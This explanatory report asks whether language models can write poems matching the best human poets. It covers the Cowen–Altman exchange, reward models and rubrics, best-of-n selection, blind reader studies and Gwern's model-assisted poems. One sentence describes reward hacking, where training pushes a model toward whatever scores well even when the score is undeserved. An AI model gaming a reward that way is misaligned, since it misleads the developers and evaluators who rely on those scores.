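# Judging whether a language model's poems equal those of the best human poets

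## The question and the claims it contains

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write poems that many people enjoy. It is hard to tell whether a model has written, or ever could write, a poem equal to the best work of a major human poet. The poets who set that standard are mostly dead, critics disagree about what makes a poem great, and there is no agreed test.

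On 17 October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, how good the then-unreleased GPT-6 would be at poetry. Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* is the transcript of their discussion, which took place in front of a conference audience. Cowen guessed that within a year some model would write a poem as good as the median poem by Pablo Neruda, the Chilean poet and Nobel laureate, meaning the middle one if all his poems were ranked. On a scale of 1 to 10, he expected models to reach 8.8 within a few years, but he was not sure they would ever reach 10. Altman gave a vaguer near-term prediction of something like "a real poet's okay poem", but said that models would eventually reach 10 and that Cowen would not care.

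The 8.8 is figurative, because no instrument measures a poem's quality to one decimal place. This report uses 10 to mean a poem equal to the best that major poets wrote, not just to their competent or typical work.

### How a judgement of a poem reaches a model

Much of what Cowen and Altman said next depends on how companies train models. First, a developer feeds the model passages from an enormous body of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the developer has a base model, which can continue almost any text, including a sonnet. If the sonnet is bad, the model will add more bad lines, because those are likely to come next.

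In the later phase, the developer has the model write many answers to a request, gives each answer a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a company that hires experts, including poets, to help AI labs measure success. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, recorded the day before the Altman interview, he distinguished between text for models to read and data that measure success. He called the second kind the most valuable because models can attempt a problem many times and learn from the scores. The adjustment uses only the scores, so a judge's admiration for something in a poem has no effect on the model unless the score reflects it.

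A program can check a sum or a piece of code, but somebody has to judge a poem, and there are several ways to do it. The simplest is a rating, where each reader gives the poem a number and the developer averages the numbers. Ratings are easy to collect, but one reader's 7 is another's 5, and the same reader may be more generous after several bad poems. A rubric splits the rating into a written list of criteria, so that a poem gains points for one feature and loses them for another.

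Pairwise comparison dispenses with the scale and asks only which of two poems is better. To turn such choices into scores, statisticians commonly assume that each poem has a hidden score and that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the scores of poems A and B. If the scores are equal, each poem is chosen half the time. A lead of one point gives A about 73% of the choices, and a lead of two points about 88%. Developers collect many human choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then supplies the reward for training the language model. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. These scores have no maximum and only place a poem relative to the others in the pool, so a poem could win every comparison in a pool of greeting-card verse without equaling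 the best human poems.

Readers can make any of these judgements in a blind test, where they guess each poem's origin or judge its quality without being told who or what wrote it. Blinding is meant to keep beliefs about the author from affecting the verdict, but it fails when a reader recognises the poem, as trained readers will with famous ones.

Labs use the same instruments to test models and to train them. A flaw does more harm in training because it changes the model instead of only misreporting what it can do. Training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, even if the score is undeserved (researchers call this reward hacking). The later phase of training may already have hurt poetry once. The essayist Gwern, who has written verse with successive OpenAI models, recalls that after some promising early versions GPT "could only rhyme", and that its darker and stranger manner gave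 way to "Hallmark blandness". By his account, poetry returned only in late 2024 and 2025, partly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gwern (2026) still finds almost all chatbot verse impoverished compared with that of old base models such as GPT-3. This is one reader's experience, and those models differed in more than their later training, but it counts against the assumption that each round of training brings a model's poems closer to the 10.

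### Cowen's worries and Altman's replies

Cowen gave Altman three reasons to doubt that models would write a poem that rates a 10. The first was about rubrics. He thought they would become good enough to produce very good poems, but that something about a 10 may be impossible to capture in any rubric. If so, more training on rubrics could be counterproductive. Suppose a rubric awards points for fresh images and a coherent structure. A great poem with a deliberately incoherent structure would score lower than a coherent poem that is only an 8, and training on the rubric would make such great poems rarer.

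A poet's response to the exchange, Second Voice's *Only Broken Vessels Prove the Clay*, takes this further. It argues that an 8 works within criteria that readers already share and can state, teach and apply with fair agreement, while a 10 changes the criteria. Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* bewildered even his fellow artists, and critics found the vocabulary for its greatness afterwards. If great poems are like that, a rubric can only describe the criteria left by the last such change. But probably not all great poems are like that, and critics probably don't always take long to recognize them. As the critic Henry Oliver remarks in The Common Reader's *How long until AI writes a great poem?*, nobody had to wait for Wordsworth's death to know that he was great.

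Altman replied that evaluations can draw on many things besides rubrics, and that people could read poems and give feedback during the process. That answers the complaint about written criteria but makes the evaluation depend entirely on the readers, and Cowen was worried about them too. If no living poet writes 10s, the people grading the models for the labs don't write them either. "You don't have William Wordsworth working for OpenAI," Cowen said. The day before, according to Conversations with Tyler, he had told Foody more bluntly that he did not trust contemporary poets and found it odd to enshrine current taste when taste changes so much.

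Altman's answer was that a person who cannot write a 10 may still be able to recognise one, and "that might be all that we need." This reply is stronger than it may sound, because the judge does not have to explain what makes a poem a 10. She can read many drafts and keep the best, which is called best-of-n selection, or her verdicts can serve as the reward in training. But a 10 has to turn up among the drafts, and she has to be extremely accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that one draft in 100,000 is a 10 and that she wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 lesser poems. From 100,000 drafts, she will accept the 10 and about 100 lesser poems. The rarer 10s are, the more accurate the judge must be, and a judge who can reliably tell a 5 from a 7 may not be nearly accurate enough.

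Cowen's last worry was that there may be no such judge, and that perhaps "humanity only decides collectively what's a 10", by a process he called a little mysterious and history-laden. Altman granted that the process drifts and that one generation rejects what another admired, but said that, whatever the process is, one could imagine it giving an AI some sort of signal. Oliver, in The Common Reader, thinks Altman's proposal covers critics and readers but leaves out poets. In his account, poets establish excellence by memorialising and inheriting from one another, critics by comparing works closely, and common readers by their own judgement. A company could in principle also track which poems later poets borrow from, but that record does not yet exist for a poem written this year.

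The two men agree that models will write competent poems, and even very good ones. They disagree about whether a company can now collect human judgments that distinguish a very good poem from a 10, in a form it can use for training.

### Four different claims

People who argue about machine poetry are often defending or attacking different propositions. At least four are in circulation:

1. **Passing.** Readers cannot tell that a machine wrote the poem.
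2. **Preference.** Readers like the poem more than the human poem beside it.
3. **Ordinary parity.** The poem is as good as a good poet's typical work.
4. **Top parity.** The poem is as good as the best ever written.

Cowen's one-year forecast was a claim of ordinary parity, and his doubt about the 10 concerns top parity.

Whether a machine poem passes as human depends heavily on who is reading. A writer for Wisdom of Crowds, though dismayed by Cowen's views, conceded that ChatGPT can produce a Neruda pastiche that might fool a reader who is not an expert on him. In a blind test with equal numbers of human and machine poems, guessing gives 50% correct, so a score near 50% means that these readers found no cue they could use. The score does not measure whether they liked the poems. A dull machine poem can pass because much published verse is also dull, and a reader may prefer a poem that she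 knows came from a machine.

A preference for a model's poems does not establish ordinary parity. Cowen raised the point with Foody, citing studies in which people often prefer the AI-generated poems although people with "taste" find them worse. Foody replied, in Conversations with Tyler, that it depends on what you are optimising for. His company mostly thinks about what heavy users of AI products want, which sometimes differs from what the top 1 percent of poetry experts would call good. Earlier in 2025, Oliver wrote in The Common Reader's *Will AI have a taste all of its own?* that taste and preference are not the same, and predicted that people who don't read poetry would declare that AI can write it well. The literary scholar Hollis Robbins, in a post that Feedbagel excerpts, likewise says that whether model output is good or great poetry is a different question from the one that studies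 of favourable ratings address.

A sceptic can answer that "taste" names the preferences of a small, self-satisfied group, and that if most readers prefer the machine's poem, it is the better poem. That may be right, but the sceptic still has to say which preference counts. A lay reader, with no special training in literature, may choose one poem after a minute and the other after a year with both. A trained judge, with a professional or graduate background in writing or literature, may choose differently from the lay reader. A study usually measures only one of these preferences.

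Cowen himself declined to move from ordinary parity to top parity, because he sees a big gap between a Neruda poem that is a 7 and one that is a 10. Neruda could write 7s and, now and then, a 10, but a model might only ever write 7s. The two claims also need different evidence. Ordinary parity is about typical work, so a test of it should sample many poems by both the model and human poets, and misjudging any one of them matters little. A single poem could establish top parity, but the conclusion would then depend entirely on judging that poem correctly.

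The stronger claims also don't always imply the weaker ones. *Second Voice* supposes that some great poems repel their first readers. If so, readers in a preference test could choose a machine's poem that deserves a 7 over one of its poems that deserves a 10.

### What readers have made of the 2026 models

Cowen's year ended in October 2026. His view was less settled than the forecast suggests. Wisdom of Crowds reports that he told another audience that models *already* wrote poems as good as the median Neruda poem. He said this before he gave Altman the more cautious version, since the event took place two weeks before the essay about it, which RealClearBooks' *The Future of Sentimental Attachments* (2025) listed on 22 October. Both times he was talking about the models of 2025.

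Gwern (2026) gives the most detailed verdict on a named 2026 model in *Human Perception at a Red Light*. In March he read a new poem by K. A. Hays in which a driver, stopped at a light, watches a child play a street piano and thinks about artificial intelligence. He did not care for it. ChatGPT's reply agreed and listed ways to strengthen the poem, so he told GPT-5.4 Pro to brainstorm ten rewrites, revise each repeatedly, rate them and print the best three. Three rival models (Kimi K2.5 Thinking, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro) criticised the results, and GPT-5.4 Pro revised them again. The strongest of the final poems, "Split-Screen", alternates log entries from a car's driving system with lines from the human at the wheel. Gwern would rather read it than Hays's original, but he calls the set "good, but not memorable". He concluded that strict form had raised the poems' minimum quality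 but not their maximum, and that they lacked ideas and allusions from outside their starting premise, which he normally supplies himself when he writes with a model.

The poet and columnist Pollitt (2026) was much harsher in *AI Is Incapable of Poetry*, published in May. She asked ChatGPT, Grok and Claude, without giving version numbers, for poems in her own style. ChatGPT had given her a jingle about a year before. This time it wrote wistful free verse, in which she found "all the tics of contemporary mediocre poetry" and one cliché after another. Grok offered to revise its poem for urgency, and the poem got worse each time. Claude wrote about a street that "does what streets do", and she asked what that was. Yet she thought dozens of magazines would probably publish the ChatGPT poem, which comes close to granting that it would pass, even though she denies that it is any good.

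Neither reading was blind. Gwern disliked the Hays poem before he asked for a better one, and Pollitt opens her column with her anger at Anthropic for using writers' books without permission. Her objections are specific enough to check against the lines she prints, and most of them hold up, including her objection that people don't fold laundry like a treaty. The two verdicts probably differ partly because the poems took different amounts of effort. Pollitt reports simple requests and a few revisions, whereas Gwern's poems were what remained after ten drafts and a round of criticism. Cowen had predicted only that some model could write a single poem at the median Neruda level, which allows any amount of drafting and discarding.

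Gwern's result modestly supports the view that a 2026 model, when pushed hard, can write a poem that one demanding reader judges as good as or better than an ordinary published poem. Neither Gwern nor Pollitt made any comparison with Neruda, and both wrote before OpenAI released GPT-6, the model Cowen had asked about. The forecast is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted. Someone would have to identify Neruda's median poem before it could be settled.

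## Choosing which poems to compare

Settling Cowen's forecast requires choosing a poem by the model as well as one by Neruda. A model's first answer to a plain request may be far worse than the best of ten thousand answers, so its best poem might match Neruda's typical one even if its typical poem does not. A comparison could also use a book of poems by each. That is a harder test in one respect, because readers can notice habits across a book that they would miss in a single poem.

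In late 2025 Gwern gave four models the first two stanzas of William Empson's "This Last Pain" and asked them to continue it. *‘The Fourth Truth Of Pain’ Graveyard* prints the 18 candidates he collected, and the word "distinct" appears in eight of them. The word wouldn't bother someone who read only one candidate, but it would tire someone who read all 18. Gwern also noticed the repetition, but he hadn't recorded which model wrote which candidate, so he couldn't say whether all four overused the word.

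The wording of the prompt also matters. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) describes a blind test in which five native speakers majoring in Korean literature read 40 sets of three poems: one by a human, one by GPT-5.2 with a baseline prompt, and one by GPT-5.2 with a refined prompt. They ranked the poems in each set by how naturally they read as human work, giving two points for first place and one for second. On average, each reader gave the human poems 48.8 points, the refined ones 45.0 and the baseline ones 26.2. The gap between the human and refined poems was small enough to be chance, though this does not prove that the two are equal, and the test did not measure quality. A test of only the baseline prompt would have shown a clear human win, but that result would have reflected the prompt as much as the model.

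### Keeping the best of many drafts

Best-of-n selection turns a small chance per poem into a large chance overall. If each draft independently has probability p of being a 10, the chance that n drafts include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each draft has a one in 1,000 chance of being a 10, a batch of 100 drafts has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 3,000 has about a 95% chance.

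How much selection helps depends on how varied the drafts are. Suppose a model's poems average 6 on Cowen's scale and their quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of them fall between 5 and 7. The best of 10 drafts will then average about 7.5, the best of 100 about 8.5, and the best of 10,000 about 9.9. If the standard deviation is only 0.5, the best of 10,000 averages about 7.9. A model that writes nearly the same competent poem every time gains little from being asked again. (These figures also assume a perfect selector, and selecting by an imperfect score loses some of the gain.)

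The bell curve is a convenient assumption. It is least reliable at the top of the scale, because the model may never write a 10, and the top is the part that matters most here.

Letting a model discard 9,999 poems is probably fair when the claim is top parity, because poets also throw away drafts, and editors and readers have picked out a poet's most famous poem from a lifetime's work. When the claim is ordinary parity, it is fair only if the human poems go through similar selection. In either case, the comparison also tests the selector. If a program does all the selecting, the poem is the work of an automated system, which can be judged as a whole, but if a person selects, she deserves some of the credit.

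### The person who prompts and picks

*The Neruda Factory*, a 2024 post by the blogger Jenn, records in unusual detail her efforts to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a convincing Neruda love sonnet. Claude's early attempts were bad. She pasted in four real sonnets and criticised what came back. Claude explained its failures well, but explaining them did not improve the next poem. She noted that she too can recognise a good Neruda poem but cannot write one.

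Then she asked Claude how it would prompt another copy of itself, and it proposed two prompts. The engineered one was a page of rules about tone, syntax and imagery, with a list of things to avoid, including neat endings. The short one told the model that it was Neruda, at dawn in Isla Negra in 1968 with Matilde asleep in his bed, and should "write what comes". She ran each prompt once in a fresh conversation. The engineered prompt produced a sonnet about a copper pot and a kitchen window, and the short one produced a prose reverie about ships in bottles. When she showed Claude both results without saying which prompt had produced each, it scored the sonnet 80 out of 100 for likeness to Neruda and the prose 45, and then wrongly attributed the sonnet to the short prompt.

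One poem from each prompt is too little to show that engineered prompts work better, and her next experiment gave mixed results. Even stricter rules produced a poem that she quite liked but that was "not neruda at all". Her favourite came from a third approach, asking for an English translation of what could be an unknown Neruda sonnet. She called it "quite beautiful", and Claude gave it 90.

By then Jenn had read more than twenty attempts. If she had published only the last one, readers might have concluded that Claude could write like Neruda. They might have concluded the opposite if she had stopped after the first two. The model stayed the same throughout, but Jenn gave it examples, complained and kept trying. A report of only the final poem would leave out her contribution.

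In Gwern's method, the models do much more of the selecting. *Elegy in a Craneyard* (2026) presents a poem of about 70 lines on Oakland's container cranes and explains how he made it. He had long thought that the cranes looked like dinosaurs in fog, but the comparison "would barely support a haiku". Then he thought of combining it with Thomas Gray's "Elegy Written in a Country Churchyard", the Old English poem "The Ruin", and the idea that cranes burning fossil fuel are in a sense dinosaurs already.

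In rough outline, models next searched the web for names and technical terms from the port's history, so that the drafts would rely less on stock vocabulary. Each model then planned and wrote 20 candidate poems, revised each at least three times, rated them and returned its best five. After several rounds, the models combined the strongest candidates into hybrids. They wrote out the stresses of every line in a hidden note so that fixing one place would not break the metre in another. Claude chose the winner from the final hybrids because the models, on average, ranked Claude's poems highest. Gwern began to read the poem in earnest only after that, and he changed few of the words.

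So his contribution to that poem was mostly at the start. The Empson project divided the work differently. Gwern leaned towards a candidate that developed Empson's image of a housemaid at a keyhole, but Kimi K2 persuaded him to choose one by Gemini about a camera obscura. The models then polished it line by line at his direction. Kimi's argument was forceful but partly mistaken, because it quoted a line from another machine-written candidate as Empson's own instruction. The judgement of whether Kimi chose well is Gwern's, and he made it after hearing that argument.

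A person can also salvage part of a failed poem. In the *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*, Gwern recalls a Kimi K2 poem that was no good as a whole but contained a striking image, in which burning coal unravels old sunlight to power the chips that run an AI. He built a three-part poem around it. A judge scoring Kimi's original would rightly have rejected it, and the results would not have recorded the image, which was the best thing in it.

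Hollis Robbins discussed another of these collaborations in *LLM Poetry and the "Greatness" Question* (7 January 2026), an essay to which *Poetry in humans and machines* (2026) responds. The poem, published in *Apollonian #1*, is an alliterative ode to laboratory mice by Gwern (2026), with four models listed beside his name in the byline. Robbins defines a great poem as one about a specific person or moment in a particular culture, written so that it reaches readers outside that culture. According to the dedication, the poem was inspired by a visit to a lab and the sight of unneeded mice being released. If Robbins is right, Gwern had therefore supplied an essential part before any model wrote a line.

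The definition is probably too narrow, because many admired poems have no such occasion. But Gwern largely agrees with her about what the models lack. He replied that software could take over the rest of his workflow, but that no prompt he had tried came close to producing the starting point. The coal image is a partial exception, because a model produced it, although Gwern had to notice it.

An experiment could measure how much the person contributes to the quality of the poems. From the same set of drafts, all written from one prompt, the person would pick one poem, a model would pick another, and a third would be drawn at random. Judges would then compare the three without knowing how each was chosen. Repeating this over many batches would show how much the person's selection adds. A separate experiment could measure the value of the starting idea by varying it and automating every later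 step. None of the poems described here went through such a test, so they are evidence about what a person and several models can do together.

### How many poems the judges must read

Judges may need to read more than a few hundred poems to show that a model rarely writes a masterpiece. To show with 95% confidence that a model, under a given prompt, writes 10s less often than once in 200 poems, they must read about 600 poems and find no 10. If the true rate were exactly one in 200, the chance of finding none in n poems would be (199/200)^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 598. In general, ruling out a rate of one in N takes about 3N poems with no 10 among them, so ruling out one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 poems, or 1,000 hours of reading at two minutes per poem.

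Even 600 poems are enough only if judges never overlook a 10. If they miss 30% of the 10s, the sceptic needs about 855 poems. The conclusion also covers only that prompt and that way of producing drafts, so the sceptic would have to start the count again with a better prompt.

For someone who wants to show that the model *does* write 10s, the trouble is again false alarms. Take 10,000 poems of which 50 really are 10s. A judge catches 70% of the 10s and wrongly passes only 2% of the rest, which would be impressive for so hard a judgement. She passes 35 real 10s, but 2% of 9,950 is 199, so most of the poems on her list are mistakes. A second judge of the same ability, reading that list, improves it a great deal if his errors are independent of hers:

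| | Real 10s | Lesser poems | Share that are 10s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All poems | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
| Passed by one judge | 35 | 199 | 15% |
| Passed by two independent judges | about 24.5 | about 4 | 86% |

However, the pair miss about half of the real 10s. This hardly matters to someone who needs a single example, but it would badly distort an estimate of how often the model succeeds.

The 86% figure is right only if the two judges make their mistakes independently, and judges of poetry seldom do. Two people who trained in similar programmes and admire the same poets will tend to be fooled by the same imitation. Suppose the second judge still passes 70% of the real 10s but also passes half of the 199 lesser poems that fooled the first. Only about 20% of the poems on the joint list are then 10s, so the second opinion has added very little. The percentage also falls when 10s are rarer,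 even if the judges are independent. If only one of the 10,000 poems were a 10, a poem that both judges passed would have about an 11% chance of being it.

### Choosing the human poems

Researchers need to choose the human poems as carefully as the model's. Good readers will recognise a famous masterpiece, which is the obvious choice for testing whether a model equals the best poets. They will then know that a human wrote it, and what critics have said about it will influence their judgement. Researchers can ask readers afterwards which poems they recognised and exclude those answers, but this removes the best-read people's judgements of the best poems.

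Judges are less likely to recognize obscure poems, but those poems may be obscure because they are not very good. Choosing great poets does not ensure that the poems are great either. Jenn suspects that about 99% of even the canonical poets' notable works is "slop-like". She looked through a sample of poems from a study of lay readers and thought that most of the human poems, and all of the machine ones, were bad. The study is evidently the one by Porter and Machery that Davis (2024) discusses in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*.

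Prize-winning work by living poets is a compromise. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) had 144 university participants read haiku by six models and human haiku that had won prizes in contemporary Japanese competitions. This kept weak human poems out of the comparison, but it also meant that prize juries had already put the human haiku through best-of-n selection, which the study lists among its limitations. Models that lose such a test may still write as well as the average entrant, and models that win have beaten poems a jury liked, which is a much lower standard than beating Bashō.

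Cowen's choice of Neruda as a benchmark also raises the problem of translation, because Neruda wrote in Spanish. An English reader who compares a model's English poem with a translated Neruda is partly judging the translator, who had to give up some of the sound to keep the meaning. A model that writes in English from the start doesn't have to make that sacrifice. It can even benefit from readers' expectations of how a translation sounds. Jenn got her best results by asking for Spanish and English versions together, and thought an English-only attempt lacked the strangeness that translated poems often have. It would be fairer to have readers of Spanish compare poems in Spanish. Otherwise, one translator could put both poems into English without knowing where either came from.

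### Checking for borrowed lines

Models can reproduce famous texts from their training data, so the best line in a poem that looks like a 10 may be someone else's. The *Graveyard* page includes a sample in which an early OpenAI model, given a page of verse to continue, reproduced William Carlos Williams's poem about the plums in the icebox almost word for word. Any trained judge would catch that, but a single line from a less familiar poem is harder to spot.

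The first of the 18 Empson candidates includes the line "Feign then what's by a decent tact believed", which Empson wrote near the end of "This Last Pain". Gwern's prompt quoted only the opening stanzas, which don't contain the word "feign", yet the word appears in 13 of the 18 candidates. Most likely, the models had been trained on the whole poem and were partly reproducing its ending while appearing to invent a new one. Kimi then praised the phrase "Feign then" in its chosen candidate for echoing Empson's tone. A judge who did not know the original could easily mistake such an echo for insight into how Empson wrote.

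A program can search for this kind of copying by finding every sequence of, say, five or more words that the poem shares with a large library of earlier texts. It then reports the fraction of the poem's words that are outside those sequences. One line of Gwern's crane elegy reads "The fog-bell tolls the knell of parting trade". Five of its eight words, from "tolls" to "parting", are Gray's, so the line would score three-eighths. But Gwern acknowledges the borrowing in the title and means readers who know Gray to recognize it. Allusion is common in poetry, so a low score only identifies lines for the judge to examine.

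A high score is even weaker evidence, because gibberish scores high too. The search misses borrowed images put in new words, lines taken from poems in other languages, and anything not in the library, which will include much of the model's training data if the developer keeps it private. The library should also contain the model's own earlier output. Two of the sonnets that Claude wrote for Jenn share a sentence in which the beloved's every gesture turns "simple air into a copper river", and a reader who saw only one of them might think Claude had come up with the image for that poem.

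## Blind tests with ordinary readers

In November 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh published the most widely reported blind test of machine poetry. Its two experiments used poems by ChatGPT-3.5, which was already an old model at the time. For the human poems, they collected five by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, skipping each poet's ten most popular poems on the website they used. They then told the model to write a short poem in the style of each poet and took the first five it produced, without refining the prompt.

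In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five imitations of that poet, and guessed whether a human or an AI had written each. They were right in 46.6% of 16,340 guesses, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. With so many guesses, chance is very unlikely to explain the shortfall, so the readers must have shared some misleading cue. The five poems they least often credited to a human were all by humans, and four of the five they most often credited to a human were by ChatGPT. About 90% of the readers read poetry a few times a year or less. But the more experienced readers did no better, except on poems they had seen before, and confident readers were wrong slightly more often.

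In the second experiment, 696 new people read ten of the poems, five by humans and five by a machine, and rated each on seven-point scales for 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm, originality and overall quality. Porter and Machery told one group that well-known poets had written all ten and another that an AI program had. A third group was told nothing about who wrote the poems and guessed after rating each one. Because each label covered both human and machine poems, the experiment could separate the effect of a poem's words from the effect of its label. The machine poems scored 1.05 points higher than the human ones for overall quality, and every machine poem scored higher than every human one. But poems scored 0.81 points higher when readers believed that a known poet had written them than when they believed that an AI had.

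Porter and Machery think that people preferred the machine poems because those were easier to understand. The imitation of Sylvia Plath is plainly about sadness, while T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" compares a newspaper's readers to a field of corn and brings in the French moralist La Rochefoucauld. Readers mistook Eliot's poem for a machine's more often than any other, according to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* When people in the first experiment explained their guesses, they wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about machine ones. On this account, readers expected to prefer the human poems, so when they liked the easier ones, they concluded that those must be human.

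A later analysis of the same data, *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), fits this account. Among the 230 people who had received no label, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each extra point they gave it for quality. The figure was nearly identical for human and machine poems. Because readers liked the machine poems more, judging authorship by how much they liked a poem tended to lead them to the wrong answer.

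### Davis's objections

The computer scientist Ernest Davis read all fifty imitations and found hardly a thought, metaphor or phrase that was at all original. One of the Ginsberg imitations calls art a beacon of hope "That helps us to cope and to cope." Most of the poems don't resemble the work of the poets they imitate. Whitman is famous for long unrhymed lines, but his imitations use rhymed four-line stanzas, as do those of nearly every other poet. Davis left one poem out of his count because it was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and another begins with a whole stanza by Emily Dickinson. The experiment counted readers as wrong if they attributed either of these poems to a human, although a human had written at least part of each.

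He objects mainly to the word "indistinguishable" in Porter and Machery's title, because a simple rule about form can tell most of the poems apart. The rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a lone couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. It classifies about 88% of the collection correctly. He devised it after seeing those poems, so it ought to fit them, but it also gets 85% right on the 702 human poems in an anthology. He expects that readers would have scored very well if they had first seen five labelled examples each of human and ChatGPT poems. Nobody has tried this with the collection, but if he is right, a model's poems pass as human only until readers learn to recognize their typical features.

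Davis accepts the explanation of why people preferred the machine poems. He thinks the real Whitman is incomparably better, but also that someone might reasonably prefer a cheery, shallow poem. He suspects that Longfellow, Kipling, Frost or Dorothy Parker would have done better with these readers than the difficult poets in the study. The choice of poets mattered a great deal in the second experiment, because its human poems were one each by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and its machine poems imitated the other five poets. Four of the five Chaucer poems in the full collection are in Middle English. With 696 readers, the average scores of those ten poems are quite precise, but ten poems are far too few to support a general conclusion about human and machine poetry.

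An experiment from the 1920s is more troubling for anyone who wants ordinary readers to identify a 10. The critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen unsigned poems and asked for written comments. George Orwell, whom Davis quotes, was startled by the results. The students gave a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes a good deal of praise, and one compared it to Keats. Another reported no reaction to a sonnet by John Donne "except disgust", and another dismissed a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins as "Pish-posh!" No machine was involved, so clever imitation can't explain the result. If the students were wrong about Donne, a panel like this could not certify that a new poem is as good as his.

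### Tests with newer models

Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, gave their model far more help than Porter and Machery did. Over seven months and fourteen sessions of about two hours, they taught GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry as if it were a student in a workshop. In each session they introduced a principle, such as avoiding clichés, and had the model write poems that followed it. They criticised the drafts, asked for revisions and had the model restate the principle in its own words for later use. They never retrained the model, which worked from the accumulated text of the lessons. Its pen name was Naomi Efron. It learned to write coherent free verse, but they could not teach it to sustain regular rhyme and metre.

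They then had it write 30 poems and chose 20, avoiding near-duplicates and aiming for a range of topics. They lost two to recording problems, leaving 18. For comparison, they took 20 poems by leading Israeli poets. Fifty humanities students and graduates each judged three poems from each source, both reading each poem and hearing a professional recording of it. The participants labelled the human poems "human" 54% of the time and the model's poems "human" 52% of the time.

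Tohar and colleagues state that this does not show the poems to be equal in literary value. Nobody asked the readers which poems were better. The test was also small. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two percentages runs from about 10 points in the model's favour to about 14 in the poets', so the readers may have had some ability to tell the poems apart that the test did not detect. People who knew Hebrew poetry well would presumably have recognised some of the leading poets' work, and the 54% suggests that few of these readers did.

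*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) reports a Czech test in which GPT-4.5 was given the beginning of a published poem and asked for one more stanza. Each of 126 readers saw either the model's stanza or the poet's. One of the originals was a free-verse poem about two old acquaintances meeting at a jellyfish museum. The model's continuation rhymed, and in it time stopped when the speaker looked into the other's eyes. Yet readers were right about who had written only 40% of the stanzas from contemporary poems. They also liked the model's stanzas more, rating them 2.0 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, against 1.4 for the poets'.

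| Test | Model | Human texts | Readers | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery | GPT-3.5 | Less popular poems by ten famous poets | 1,634 | 46.6% |
| Tohar and colleagues | GPT-4, after a workshop | Poems by leading Israeli poets | 50 | 51.0% |
| Marklová and colleagues | GPT-4.5 | Stanzas by Czech poets | 126 | 45.8% |
| *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* | GPT-5 | Prize-winning haiku | 24 | 49.3% |
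| The same | Gemini 2.5 | The same | 24 | 50.3% |
| The same | StableLM-7B | The same | 24 | 52.4% |

The last row is a reason to doubt that these scores measure progress. The Japanese readers found haiku by StableLM-7B, a small open model, about as hard to spot as GPT-5's. Once a model reaches 50%, the test can't measure further improvement, and a small model can reach 50% in a short form.

The result also depends on which human poems are used. *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) used poems by 11 present-day authors, partly collected from social media. Readers correctly identified 45% of the machine poems and 42.5% of the human ones. But "love u" is one of the most frequent word pairs in the human poems, so a machine poem doesn't have to be very good to pass as one of them. Education in older poetry doesn't seem to help readers much.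 In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four people with more than ten years' education in classical Chinese poetry each judged 600 poems and did badly.

A *New York Times* quiz in March 2026 asked readers which passages they preferred instead of having them guess the author. Claude Opus 4.5 picked five passages by well-known authors and wrote its own version of each. In the poetry pair, 52% of quiz takers chose the opening of Elizabeth Bishop's "The Fish" and 48% chose Claude's lines about burying an owl, according to the forum post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*. Recognition may have helped Bishop, since the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that one of the human passages is probably familiar to any reader of modern American poetry. With prose, lay readers have preferred a model's imitations of an author once the model had trained on that author's complete works, as Mauk notes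 in *A simple question about AI and art*.

None of these tests used poems by a model released in 2026. Newer models would probably pass too, since much weaker ones did.

### What one reading can measure

Bishop's poem shows what a quick comparison misses. In the quiz excerpt, the speaker has caught a "tremendous" fish that doesn't fight. According to the forum post, the adjective leads the reader to expect a struggle, so the fish's surrender comes as a sad surprise. A careful reader can get this from a few sentences. But the excerpt stops long before the speaker finds five old hooks grown into the fish's mouth, each from a line it broke, and lets the fish go. Only someone rereading the poem knows, at the opening, that the fish that "hadn't fought at all" had won five earlier fights.

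Porter and Machery's raters had little time to reread the poems. They were paid $2.00, which Porter and Machery give as $11.99 an hour, so the whole task took about ten minutes, or one minute per poem, including about fifteen questions on each. The machine poems had their biggest lead in rhythm, at 1.17 points, while their 0.06-point lead in originality could easily be chance. All 14 ratings tended to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.77 (1 would be perfect agreement), so the readers seem to have based them all on one general impression of each poem.

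That impression has some value, because readers may never return to a poem they did not enjoy at first. It probably reflects how smoothly the poem reads and how clearly it conveys its mood. But it favours poems that readers can fully grasp in one reading, and developers who train models on quick crowd votes build in the same bias.

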